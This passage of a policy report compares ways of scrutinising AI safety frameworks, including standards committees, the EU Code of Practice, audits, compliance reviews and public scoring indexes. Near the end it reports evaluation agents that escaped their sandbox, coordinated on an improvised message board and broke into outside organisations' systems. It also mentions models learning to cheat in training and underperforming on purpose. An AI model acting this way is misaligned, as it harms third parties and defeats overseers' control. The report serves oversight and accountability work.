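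*How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, a 2020 opinion piece in Aviation Week by Mark Roboff, the SAE committee's chairman, said the committee had more than 500 members, made up of engineers, scientists and research fellows. They aimed to have an accepted method by autumn 2022. Roboff compared the task to licensing a pilot. An examiner can't read the neurons in a pilot's brain, so aviation relies on ground school and a test flight. The equivalents for a neural network would be checks that its training data represent the real world, and demanding tests in a simulator.

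The committee published a statement of concerns in April 2021, about half a year later than Roboff had expected, and a taxonomy in December 2024. The taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), is 25 pages long and expressly offers no guidance or safety considerations. More than two years after the original target, the committee had published a list of problems and a set of terms. Both were probably necessary, since 500 people can't agree on requirements if they use the same words differently, but neither explains how to get a system approved.

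The standard, ED-324, reached open consultation in August 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from members and non-members. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes extensive comments from across the industry and gives a new target of the third quarter of 2026, almost four years after the first target.

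#### What the committee could not agree on

Aviation engineers assign each part of a system one of five assurance levels according to how bad a failure would be, from A for failures that could destroy the aircraft to E for those with no effect on safety. The first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, explains that there was no agreement yet on guidance for A or B. The European regulator, EASA, had similarly decided to accept machine learning only at the lower levels at first.

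Regulators take part in the committee but don't have to accept its work. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard would arrive too late for its own rules. The US regulator, the FAA, objected that the draft put more emphasis on how engineers develop a model than on how the finished model behaves. It wants manufacturers to show, for example, how large the model's errors are likely to be, how much a small change in the input alters the output, and whether the data cover every valid input. The weakness the FAA objected to is similar to that of ISO/IEC 42001, although ED-324 covers the engineering in much more detail.

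The regulators also didn't wait for the committee. The FAA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace agreed on what evidence would be enough to approve a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. They chose a level D function, in which the pilot always makes the decision. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, and these referred to the ED-324 draft. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 EASA had not yet answered the public comments but had extended its guidance paper to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

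### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is hard to classify because no standards body voted on it, but it also wasn't written by a company, as safety frameworks are. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, most of them academics or researchers, to write it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Around 1,000 participants, including AI developers, other companies, civil society groups and academics, could comment on three drafts in writing and at meetings.

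The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The process took less than a year, so it was several times faster than the aviation committee's.

Part of the speed came from skipping the steps that slow down a standards committee. Participants had no vote, and the chairs could settle a dispute by choosing the wording themselves. The chairs explained the main changes between drafts in general terms, but did not publish an answer to each comment. If the hospital engineer had taken part, she could have compared the drafts to see whether her idea had survived, but if it hadn't, she might never have learned why. The chairs also held separate workshops with the developers of general-purpose models, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access. These developers knew best what was feasible, though they also had the most to gain from weak wording.

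In these respects the Code resembles a very large consultation, but it has a legal role that no peer review has. The Commission and the EU's member states approved it as adequate, and until a harmonised European standard is available, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

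The developers could therefore influence the text and then decline to sign it. Standards committees have the same problem, since most standards are voluntary. But a company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### Does consensus make a rule legitimate?

The argument for consensus is that people affected by a rule should be able to object to it and get an answer. ISO/IEC connects its procedures to six World Trade Organization principles, including openness, transparency and impartiality, and international standards have a special status in trade law. Consensus also has a practical benefit that Rolls-Royce can't get from its own framework, even if many experts praise it. If the FAA and EASA both accept ED-324, a manufacturer can prepare one set of evidence for both.

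The committee's leadership decides whose agreement counts. Under the Directives, it determines case by case which interests are "concerned" and whether opposition is sustained, though an opponent can appeal. Non-profit organisations that meet certain conditions can join as liaison members, and their comments are treated like a country's, but they can't vote. Few patients or job applicants have time to follow a draft for three years. Consensus is therefore good evidence that the participants can accept a rule, but weaker evidence that the people exposed to the risk would.

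#### Slowness

If an ISO project on frontier safety frameworks had started when Anthropic published the first one, in September 2023, the committee would have had until September 2026 to reach its final vote, or until September 2027 with a one-year extension. In the meantime, Anthropic revised its framework to version 3.4.

Committees can move faster when a need is urgent by publishing what ISO and IEC call a Publicly Available Specification, which requires only an eight-week ballot and a simple majority. Within six years, the committee has to convert it into another kind of document or let it lapse. Stability also has advantages, since an aircraft manufacturer couldn't work with requirements that changed every few months. For frontier AI, this suggests standardising what changes slowly, such as how to report an incident or disclose a redaction, and leaving thresholds for particular models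 to documents that people can revise quickly. Peer review is better suited to these quickly revised documents than to the standards.

#### The lowest common denominator

The hospital engineer's comment shows how a committee can weaken a requirement until everyone accepts it. ED-324 is a partial counterexample. Its committee couldn't agree on levels A and B, which cover the most dangerous systems, so it left them out. That is more honest than writing a weak rule, but it leaves those systems without a standard where one would matter most.

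A standard with a low minimum may still improve the worst performers, and companies can do more than it requires. Companies also weaken rules they write themselves, as Rolls-Royce did in version 2.0 of its Aletheia Framework and frontier developers did in revisions that Zhu compared. A standards committee at least needs other people to accept a weaker draft.

#### Industry dominance

The aviation group's two chairs on the European side work for Airbus and Thales, and its secretary works for another manufacturer. This is partly unavoidable, because few people outside the industry know how to put a neural network into an aircraft. It helps that regulators take part, and the FAA's objection shows that they don't simply approve what manufacturers write.

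A company has even more control over a peer review of its framework than over a formal standard. But most readers understand that the framework is the company's own view, while a document with "ISO" or "EN" in front of its number looks neutral even if competitors in one industry wrote most of it. Readers could more easily judge how neutral a standard is if committees published their members' employers and the comments they rejected.

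### From a company's framework to a standard

There seems to be no documented case of a company's AI safety framework going through outside peer review and then becoming a formal standard. The closest examples each lack one part of this.

Bezzecchi and colleagues name three documents that the aviation committee considered: a University of York method for assuring machine learning, a white paper from a French research project, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. None of them is a company's internal rulebook, but they show that a committee can borrow ideas from existing work.

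ETSI's security standard has a clearer history. The British government consulted the public on a voluntary code for AI cybersecurity in 2024 and published it in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that spring and into the European standard by January 2026. In this case, outside criticism of a voluntary document did come before standardisation, but a government wrote the document rather than a company.

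Frontier developers' frameworks have influenced the EU Code, which requires signatories with the most capable models to write a safety and security framework. METR and Anthropic had introduced that idea less than two years earlier. But the Code isn't a standard, and it is hard to trace any clause to an outside reviewer's comment on one company's framework.

An ISO/IEC committee can adopt an external organisation's document as a Publicly Available Specification, and the chair can start the ballot. To offer its Aletheia Framework this way, Rolls-Royce would first have to let the committee circulate an altered version, which the framework's current licence forbids. The committee would probably notice that principles 28 and 29 are the same. It would also have to replace phrases that only make sense inside Rolls-Royce and decide which principles are requirements and which are advice.

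The company's peer review would be most useful to the committee as a list of objections with the company's answers. For instance, if a reviewer had shown that small firms can't afford an independent security expert, the committee could address that problem from the start instead of discovering it at the enquiry stage. Rolls-Royce has not published such a list from its 2020 review, so a committee would have to ask the same questions again.

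## How independent audit and public scoring compare

A company can adopt a good standard and then ignore it, so somebody has to check what it actually does. Auditors do this from inside the company, usually under contract, while public scorers work from outside, whether or not the company wants them to.

### What makes an examination an audit

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires staff to look at every alarm from a monitoring system within 24 hours, and the developer hires an outsider to check whether they do. Whether her work counts as an audit depends on how she does it.

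She and the company have to agree on the criterion before she starts. Here it is 24 hours, and she can't decide afterwards that 30 was close enough or that 12 would have been wiser.

She also needs enough evidence, and she has to choose it herself. If 5% of the alarms were late, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). So if all 60 are fine, she can be fairly confident that fewer than one alarm in 20 is late, but this doesn't hold if the company picked the 60.

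Auditors' independence is harder to secure because the company being audited usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

An auditor has to commit to a conclusion. A financial auditor can conclude that the accounts meet the criteria, that they meet them apart from stated exceptions, that they don't meet them, or that there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Brundage and colleagues note that the public tends to think an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise less than that, even when they find that the accounts meet the criteria.

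### Checking a company against its own framework

A compliance review assesses a company against its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out how an outsider could conduct one. They call it a "review" rather than an "audit" because audits more often test compliance with legal duties, follow a more standardised process and give more assurance. They group their options for six practical questions into three packages.

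| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) | A Big Four firm and an organisation that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| What do they see? | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and reports, and interviews with staff | Also everyday messages, system logs and the models |
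| How do they test compliance? | Grade each promise as written | Turn the key promises into specific checks | Use a much longer list of checks |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for major customers, industry bodies and government | A public summary, with private details for the same groups |
| What if the company falls short? | Nothing has to wait | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until a wider set of key areas complies |
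| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company could choose the first package, have an accounting firm read its organisation chart, and announce that it had been independently reviewed. It wouldn't have to publish the result or delay anything. Homewood and colleagues admit that such high-level documents give only limited assurance of actual compliance, but they think a leading developer could manage either of the first two packages for its first review.

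They recommend pairing two kinds of reviewer because no single kind has all the necessary skills. They rate the Big Four accounting firms high on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review.

#### Turning a promise into a check

Many promises are too vague to test. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking a promise into "controls", each of which a reviewer can mark yes or no. For example, if a company promises to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might be that two named people monitor it, the company has a procedure for escalating incidents, someone sorts users' feedback, the threat model is reviewed every quarter, and staff meet about the safety case after each release.

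This helps, but a company could hold every meeting and still not notice that its safety case had become false. Some commitments also leave nothing to check. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so it would comply whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace such clauses with conditions that require a consultation.

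#### What it costs

Homewood and colleagues say a review requires fees for the reviewer, staff time for interviews, management's time, and lawyers to oversee what the reviewer may see, but they don't estimate its cost in money. Some of these demands are the same however small the review is, so they burden small companies most. A company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and by running an internal check first.

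Outside review also carries risks that are harder to budget for. A reviewer who has seen a company's security systems could leak their weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties of various kinds at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a written record that the company knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence.

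The timing of a review also matters, because employees may behave better when they know one is due. Homewood and colleagues point out that tying reviews to model releases takes advantage of this, since staff then take the most care when the risk is highest. Companies are likely to resist this timing because a bad result could delay the release.

### The AstraZeneca audit

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes in detail an outside audit that used a company's own AI principles as its criteria, though the company, AstraZeneca, makes medicines. AstraZeneca adopted five principles in November 2020. Its AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. A year later it brought in a large professional services firm, whose name is confidential, to find out how far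 the business had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people.

The auditors examined how AstraZeneca as a whole governed its AI, then looked closely at selected projects that built or used AI, by reading documents and questioning the people responsible. Rather than a checklist, they preferred open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system is "fair". Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts argued about such questions.

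The auditors didn't review any source code, data sets or model outputs. One employee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi reply that auditing a company's processes requires less access to confidential material and can improve systems that don't exist yet. But they accept that such an audit can't verify what effects a system that keeps learning will have over time.

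#### Difficulties inside the company

AstraZeneca's first problem was deciding what counted as AI. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians didn't want new paperwork for methods they had used for years. The company settled on a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that sorts patients into different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis.

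This was practical, but it made it difficult to compile a full inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify and select the projects for close examination. That is a serious weakness in an audit, because a manager could leave out an embarrassing project. The company in the earlier example mustn't pick the 60 alarms for the same reason.

Different parts of AstraZeneca also understood "risk" differently. Researchers who worked with patient data thought of harm to patients, while the sales side thought of money and contracts. Some parts of the business still hadn't heard of the document that turned the principles into rules, even though the company had spent more than six months agreeing on the principles and another year spreading them.

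Systems bought from suppliers were another gap. The rules called for robust, inclusive training data, but when the auditors asked about the data behind one system, an employee said they had tried and failed to get access to it. Mökander and Floridi warn that if the rules don't cover bought-in systems, a company may be tempted to outsource its most sensitive projects.

#### The bill

The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly three times the effort that went into the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. Mökander and Floridi still call the audit relatively light-touch. AstraZeneca also had about four full-time staff working on AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

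Mökander and Floridi disclose that AstraZeneca funds Mökander's doctorate through a studentship administered by Oxford, and acknowledge that their study did not measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved. The study describes the auditing process but doesn't give the auditors' verdict on each principle, so the public can learn a good deal from it about how the audit went, but not how well AstraZeneca did.

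### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to trust an audit. An auditor who has read some policies and one who has spent a year with the models might both write "we found no failures", but the second auditor's finding deserves more trust. Unlike Homewood's reviewers, the auditors in Brundage's proposal would also judge a company against the law and good industry practice.

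| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its safety filters on or off, its chain of thought, some internal documents and key staff | Some honest mistakes, mostly about one system | Possible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents, and staff in several departments | More mistakes, including some in how the company runs | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
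| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to look into any concern | Subtle mistakes and some deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusions rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

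At AAL-2, an auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests to check that staff had run them as described. The auditor would also look for signs that a model was underperforming on purpose, and check that the model examined was the one the public was using. METR could do little of this in its 2025 reviews and had to rely on written assurances for much of the information it needed.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. By the definitions used here it was peer review, because METR was judging the quality of an argument and nobody had set criteria for a passing argument in advance. The disagreement is mostly about wording, and under either label the review was probably better at catching mistakes than lies.

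#### Auditing the wrong thing

An audit can mislead even when all its findings are correct. For example, an auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well protected while the company's engineers are using a stronger version with access to internal systems and no filters. Or the auditor might test the chatbot in March, and in April the company might connect it to a new tool that makes it more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors", in which people treat a part as if it were the whole.

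Their remedy is to audit the whole company, including its unreleased models, computing hardware and decision-making. They also want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when any of them changes. This makes sense, but it greatly increases the cost, and a company that releases something new every few weeks would need almost constant auditing.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

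Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or might gain from a larger market for them, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Because of these ties, they know the subject better than most people but also have an interest in concluding that the world needs more auditing. They acknowledge that auditing as they define it did not exist at the end of 2025.

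### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer that wants a formal result now can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard discussed in the previous section. The developer hires a certification body, since ISO and IEC don't issue certificates. The body's auditors normally read the developer's documents first, then interview staff and sample records to check whether staff work as the documents describe. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

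The certificate means that the auditors found that the company's management system met the standard within a stated scope. The standard sets no risk limits and has no test for models, so the certificate doesn't show that a model stayed within a risk limit or passed a test. It also doesn't show that the company kept the promises in its frontier safety framework, unless the company had made that framework part of the certified system.

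A certificate's scope can matter more than the certificate itself. A developer could certify the department that runs its customer chatbot but not the one that trains new models, and both departments would appear under the same company name on a website.

The public also seldom sees the audit reports. Homewood and colleagues observe that technology companies advertise certificates for other standards, such as ISO 27001 for information security, but share the audit reports only under non-disclosure agreements. The specialist firms that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 mostly work with companies that build applications on top of AI models, so they may have little experience with the models themselves.

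### A weak framework followed and a strong one ignored

Two invented developers, Larch and Rowan, show why it matters which kind of scrutiny a company chooses.

Larch, a hypothetical company, has a safety framework with three rules: staff must test each new model for dangerous knowledge of biology "as appropriate", discuss any worrying result, and keep a record. Staff would comply fully with this framework even if they asked a new model 20 multiple-choice questions, got a worrying result, discussed it for half an hour, wrote the minutes, and released the model that afternoon.

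Rowan's framework requires a trial in which 40 novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. A committee with the power to stop the release must receive the results at least 30 days before launch. Then a competitor announces a new model. Rowan cuts the trial to six people and launches, and the committee gets the results a week later.

| Type of scrutiny | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review of the framework's text | Detects the weak rules | Misses the broken ones |
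| Public scoring of the text | Gives a low score | Gives a high score |
| Compliance review | Passes the company, perhaps with a note about vague wording | Detects the failure if the reviewer sees dated records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Probably passes the company | May detect the failure if this release is in the sample |
| Audit against outside criteria | Detects the weak rules if the criteria are strict enough | Detects the failure if access is good enough |

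The minimalist compliance review would probably miss Rowan's failure. The organisation chart shows a committee, and the board minutes may record that the committee considered the trial. To detect the failure, the reviewer would need the dates of the trial report and the launch, or an honest conversation with a committee member.

Only the audit against outside criteria can detect both failures, but it needs good criteria as well as good access. If the law only required a company to "consider" biological risk, Larch would pass this audit too.

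Outsiders can sometimes catch a broken promise without internal access. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. Anyone could see this because xAI had promised to publish something, whereas Rowan's late committee meeting would leave no public trace.

A company can also easily weaken a strict framework, as xAI did. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on hacking tests. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August 2025. A compliance review that used only the final text would have no reason to mention them.

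### Scoring twelve frameworks

Public scoring is a form of uninvited review, which solves the problem of independence rather neatly but leaves the scorers with little private evidence.

In their December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, they published a percentage score, quotations from the framework, their reasons, and a suggested improvement. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on finding, measuring and treating risks, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

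The companies' scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. All of them scored poorly on setting a limit on the risk they would accept, and almost none had a process for discovering kinds of danger that nobody had listed yet. Half or more scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk.

#### What the composite means

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies for each criterion.

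Suppose two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 80% and 10%, and the other scores 20% and 70%. Each company averages 45%, but the composite takes the higher score on each criterion, 80% and 70%, and averages 75%.

The composite is a good answer to a company that says the criteria are impossible to meet, because somebody has already written down each of the commitments in it. But it doesn't prove that one company could adopt them all, since some may be expensive or hard to combine. It also doesn't show whether a framework scoring 54% would be safe. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a threshold that was far too high.

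The latest version of the study contains two figures for the composite. The summary gives 54% and the results section gives 51%. The whole difference comes from one of the four equally weighted parts, on analysing and evaluating risk, where the ceiling is 39% in one place and 28% in the other:

- (75 + 54 + 47 + 39) / 4 = 53.75, or about 54%
- (75 + 54 + 47 + 28) / 4 = 51%

The higher figure is probably right. OpenAI scored 28% on that part, so a ceiling of 28% would mean that no other company beat it on any criterion that counted. More likely, somebody copied the highest company score into the composite's row. With either figure, the typical company has only about a third of what its competitors have shown they can write.

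The scores are out of date for some companies. Even the latest version of the study assesses Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) covers more than frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from the harm their products already cause to their plans for controlling far more capable AI. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area from A to F.

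Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− each. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place. Plans for controlling far more capable AI were the weakest area, with no grade above a D+. The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development unilaterally.

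Five companies appear in both rankings.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, framework only | Future of Life Institute, overall (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |

The two rankings match at the top and bottom but reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework, while other indexes also give credit for work such as safety research. The first column shows which companies have promised more, while the second is a broader opinion about how responsibly each company behaves.

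The institute's grades are also harder to check. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages. If three experts gave a company a B and four gave it a D, readers would see roughly a C and wouldn't know the experts had disagreed. In Stelling and colleagues' work, a critic can look up a single score and dispute the reason for it.

One of the institute's indicators is whether outsiders have reviewed a company's safety evaluations, so a developer can raise its grade a little by commissioning a peer review. This is a useful incentive if the index's experts consider what the reviewers could see and not just whether a review took place.

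### Objections from the companies' side

A company with a poor score can object that the scorers chose the wrong criteria. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria, which borrow from older high-risk industries, aspirational. Scorers can fairly defend holding a young industry to practices that others developed over decades, because frontier developers themselves warn of disasters on the scale those industries face, and the composite shows how much is already possible.

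The objection is stronger against two of the institute's 37 indicators, which record whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. A company could reasonably say that these measure its agreement with the institute as much as its safety. But removing two indicators would probably not turn an F into a B.

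Companies can also object that scorers haven't seen the private evidence. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies that have good practices but document little of them, and overrate those that promise a lot and do little. They defend their method by arguing that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so a commitment outsiders can't read doesn't serve that purpose.

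The institute's questionnaire lets companies supply some of the information that scorers lack. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it, and the other four did not. A company that doesn't respond has little basis for complaining that the scorers lacked information. If its private evidence is too sensitive for a questionnaire, the company could show it to an auditor and publish the auditor's conclusion.

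### Audit laws and pledges

California's SB 53, which is in force, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Such laws can still help by giving auditors criteria that the company didn't write. Brundage and colleagues compared the two state laws with the four kinds of risk they think an audit should cover. The laws fully cover information security, partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended AI behaviour, and don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The EU's Code of Practice fully covers the first three kinds and partly covers the fourth.

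Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early for evaluators and couldn't find any. These tests assess the model, so an evaluator could do them well without learning whether the company had followed the rest of its framework.

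California legislators have also considered regulating AI auditors and certifiers. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence might attract companies, but if a certifier were lax, injured people could lose their claims. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. In those versions, neither bill required frontier developers to commission an audit.

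Other commitments are only promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and its value will depend on details such as who picks the auditor, which criteria the auditor uses and whether anyone outside the company sees the result. The value of the annual compliance reviews that Anthropic and G42 have promised depends on similar details, except that the company's own framework sets the criteria.

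Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic partly fulfilled its commitment in October, when a METR team began to receive employee-like access.

An embedded evaluator could learn things that no visiting auditor would. An evaluator embedded at Rowan might have heard that the trial had shrunk from 40 people to six on the day it happened. But the pledge is mainly about access. To produce an audit, she would also need fixed criteria and the right to publish a formal conclusion. She would also have to stay independent of the people she works alongside, which may get harder the longer she is there.

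## Whether outside review makes a framework better

The case for outside review of a safety framework depends on four premises:

1. People inside the company miss faults in its safety work, or notice them and find reasons to carry on.
2. Outside reviewers find some of those faults.
3. The company changes something because of what they find.
4. The change lowers the risk.

The argument needs all four steps, and the losses at each one add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's safety work has 100 serious faults. Staff miss or excuse 40 of them, reviewers find 30% of those 40, the company acts on half of what they find, and two-thirds of its changes work. The review then fixes four faults. That may be well worth the trouble if one of them would have caused a disaster, but anyone who hears only that experts reviewed the framework will probably assume the review fixed more.

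### What insiders miss and what they excuse

Two sets of incidents in 2026 support the first premise, both from companies' tests of how well AI models can hack. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board.

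On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using such a message board. OpenAI writes in its technical report that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test run. Testing stopped after a server failure in early July and resumed on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using, knew about the mistake. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.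 Rep. Casar's office told the company that nothing in Anthropic's earlier reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic missed its fault, while OpenAI's responders saw part of theirs and let the test continue. An outsider could therefore have told Anthropic something new, but one who reported the message board to OpenAI's responders on 28 June would have told them what they already knew. OpenAI seems to have needed someone who understood what the message board meant and had the authority to stop the run.

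Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers on its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in a different safeguard, the company's bioweapon filters, that ended in April 2026.

Company staff also catch many problems themselves. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after staff saw signs that it was learning to cheat. During a month-long freeze in the spring, the company flagged problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using.

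A company could test the first premise by keeping a register of serious faults that records who saw each one first, when, and what they did about it. Public incident reports can't show the total number of serious faults, because companies rarely report faults that were quietly fixed.

### Planted errors and split committees

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real safety framework, so nobody can say what share of them a reviewer finds. Researchers who study medical journals avoided this problem by adding errors to papers themselves. Schroter and colleagues (2008) took three papers, added nine major and five minor errors, and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that 418 to 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average, they found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors. *The Peer Review Process* reports that in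 an earlier study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors added.

Adding reviewers should help. Reviewers who find an average of 2.6 out of nine errors catch 29% of them. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, five reviewers would together find about 82% of the errors (1 − 0.71⁵). In practice they would find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to find and people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

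The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested whether reviewers agree. In 2014 they split the reviewers at random into two committees and had both judge about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, a design described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23.0%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

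About 22.7% of papers were accepted, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, of them. The real committees disagreed less often, but each still rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of these disagreements were over borderline papers, and the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement.

#### What carries over to frameworks

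Someone who reads a framework once, alone, with no chance to ask questions, is in much the same position as a BMJ reviewer. If three such readers each missed major errors at the rate BMJ reviewers did, all three would miss a given major error about 36% of the time. A company with three favourable reports shouldn't conclude that its framework has no serious faults.

But a framework reviewer can have more time and better access than a journal reviewer. METR's questions, for example, led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Claude Opus 4. Sometimes a company finds problems just by preparing for a review. Anthropic found the fourth hacking incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, before METR had examined them, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

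In other ways, framework reviewers have a harder job. Medical researchers broadly agree on what a good trial looks like, while experts on frontier AI still argue about what would count as adequate evidence of safety. Some faults also aren't in the framework's text. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests was a network setting, so even a large group of experts could have read the company's framework without finding it.

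The NeurIPS results apply mainly to verdicts. If one panel calls a framework adequate, an equally good panel might not. But most framework reviewers produce a list of objections, and it helps if two panels list different ones. Both conference experiments measured agreement rather than accuracy, and two committees can agree and both be wrong.

### Did the review cause the change?

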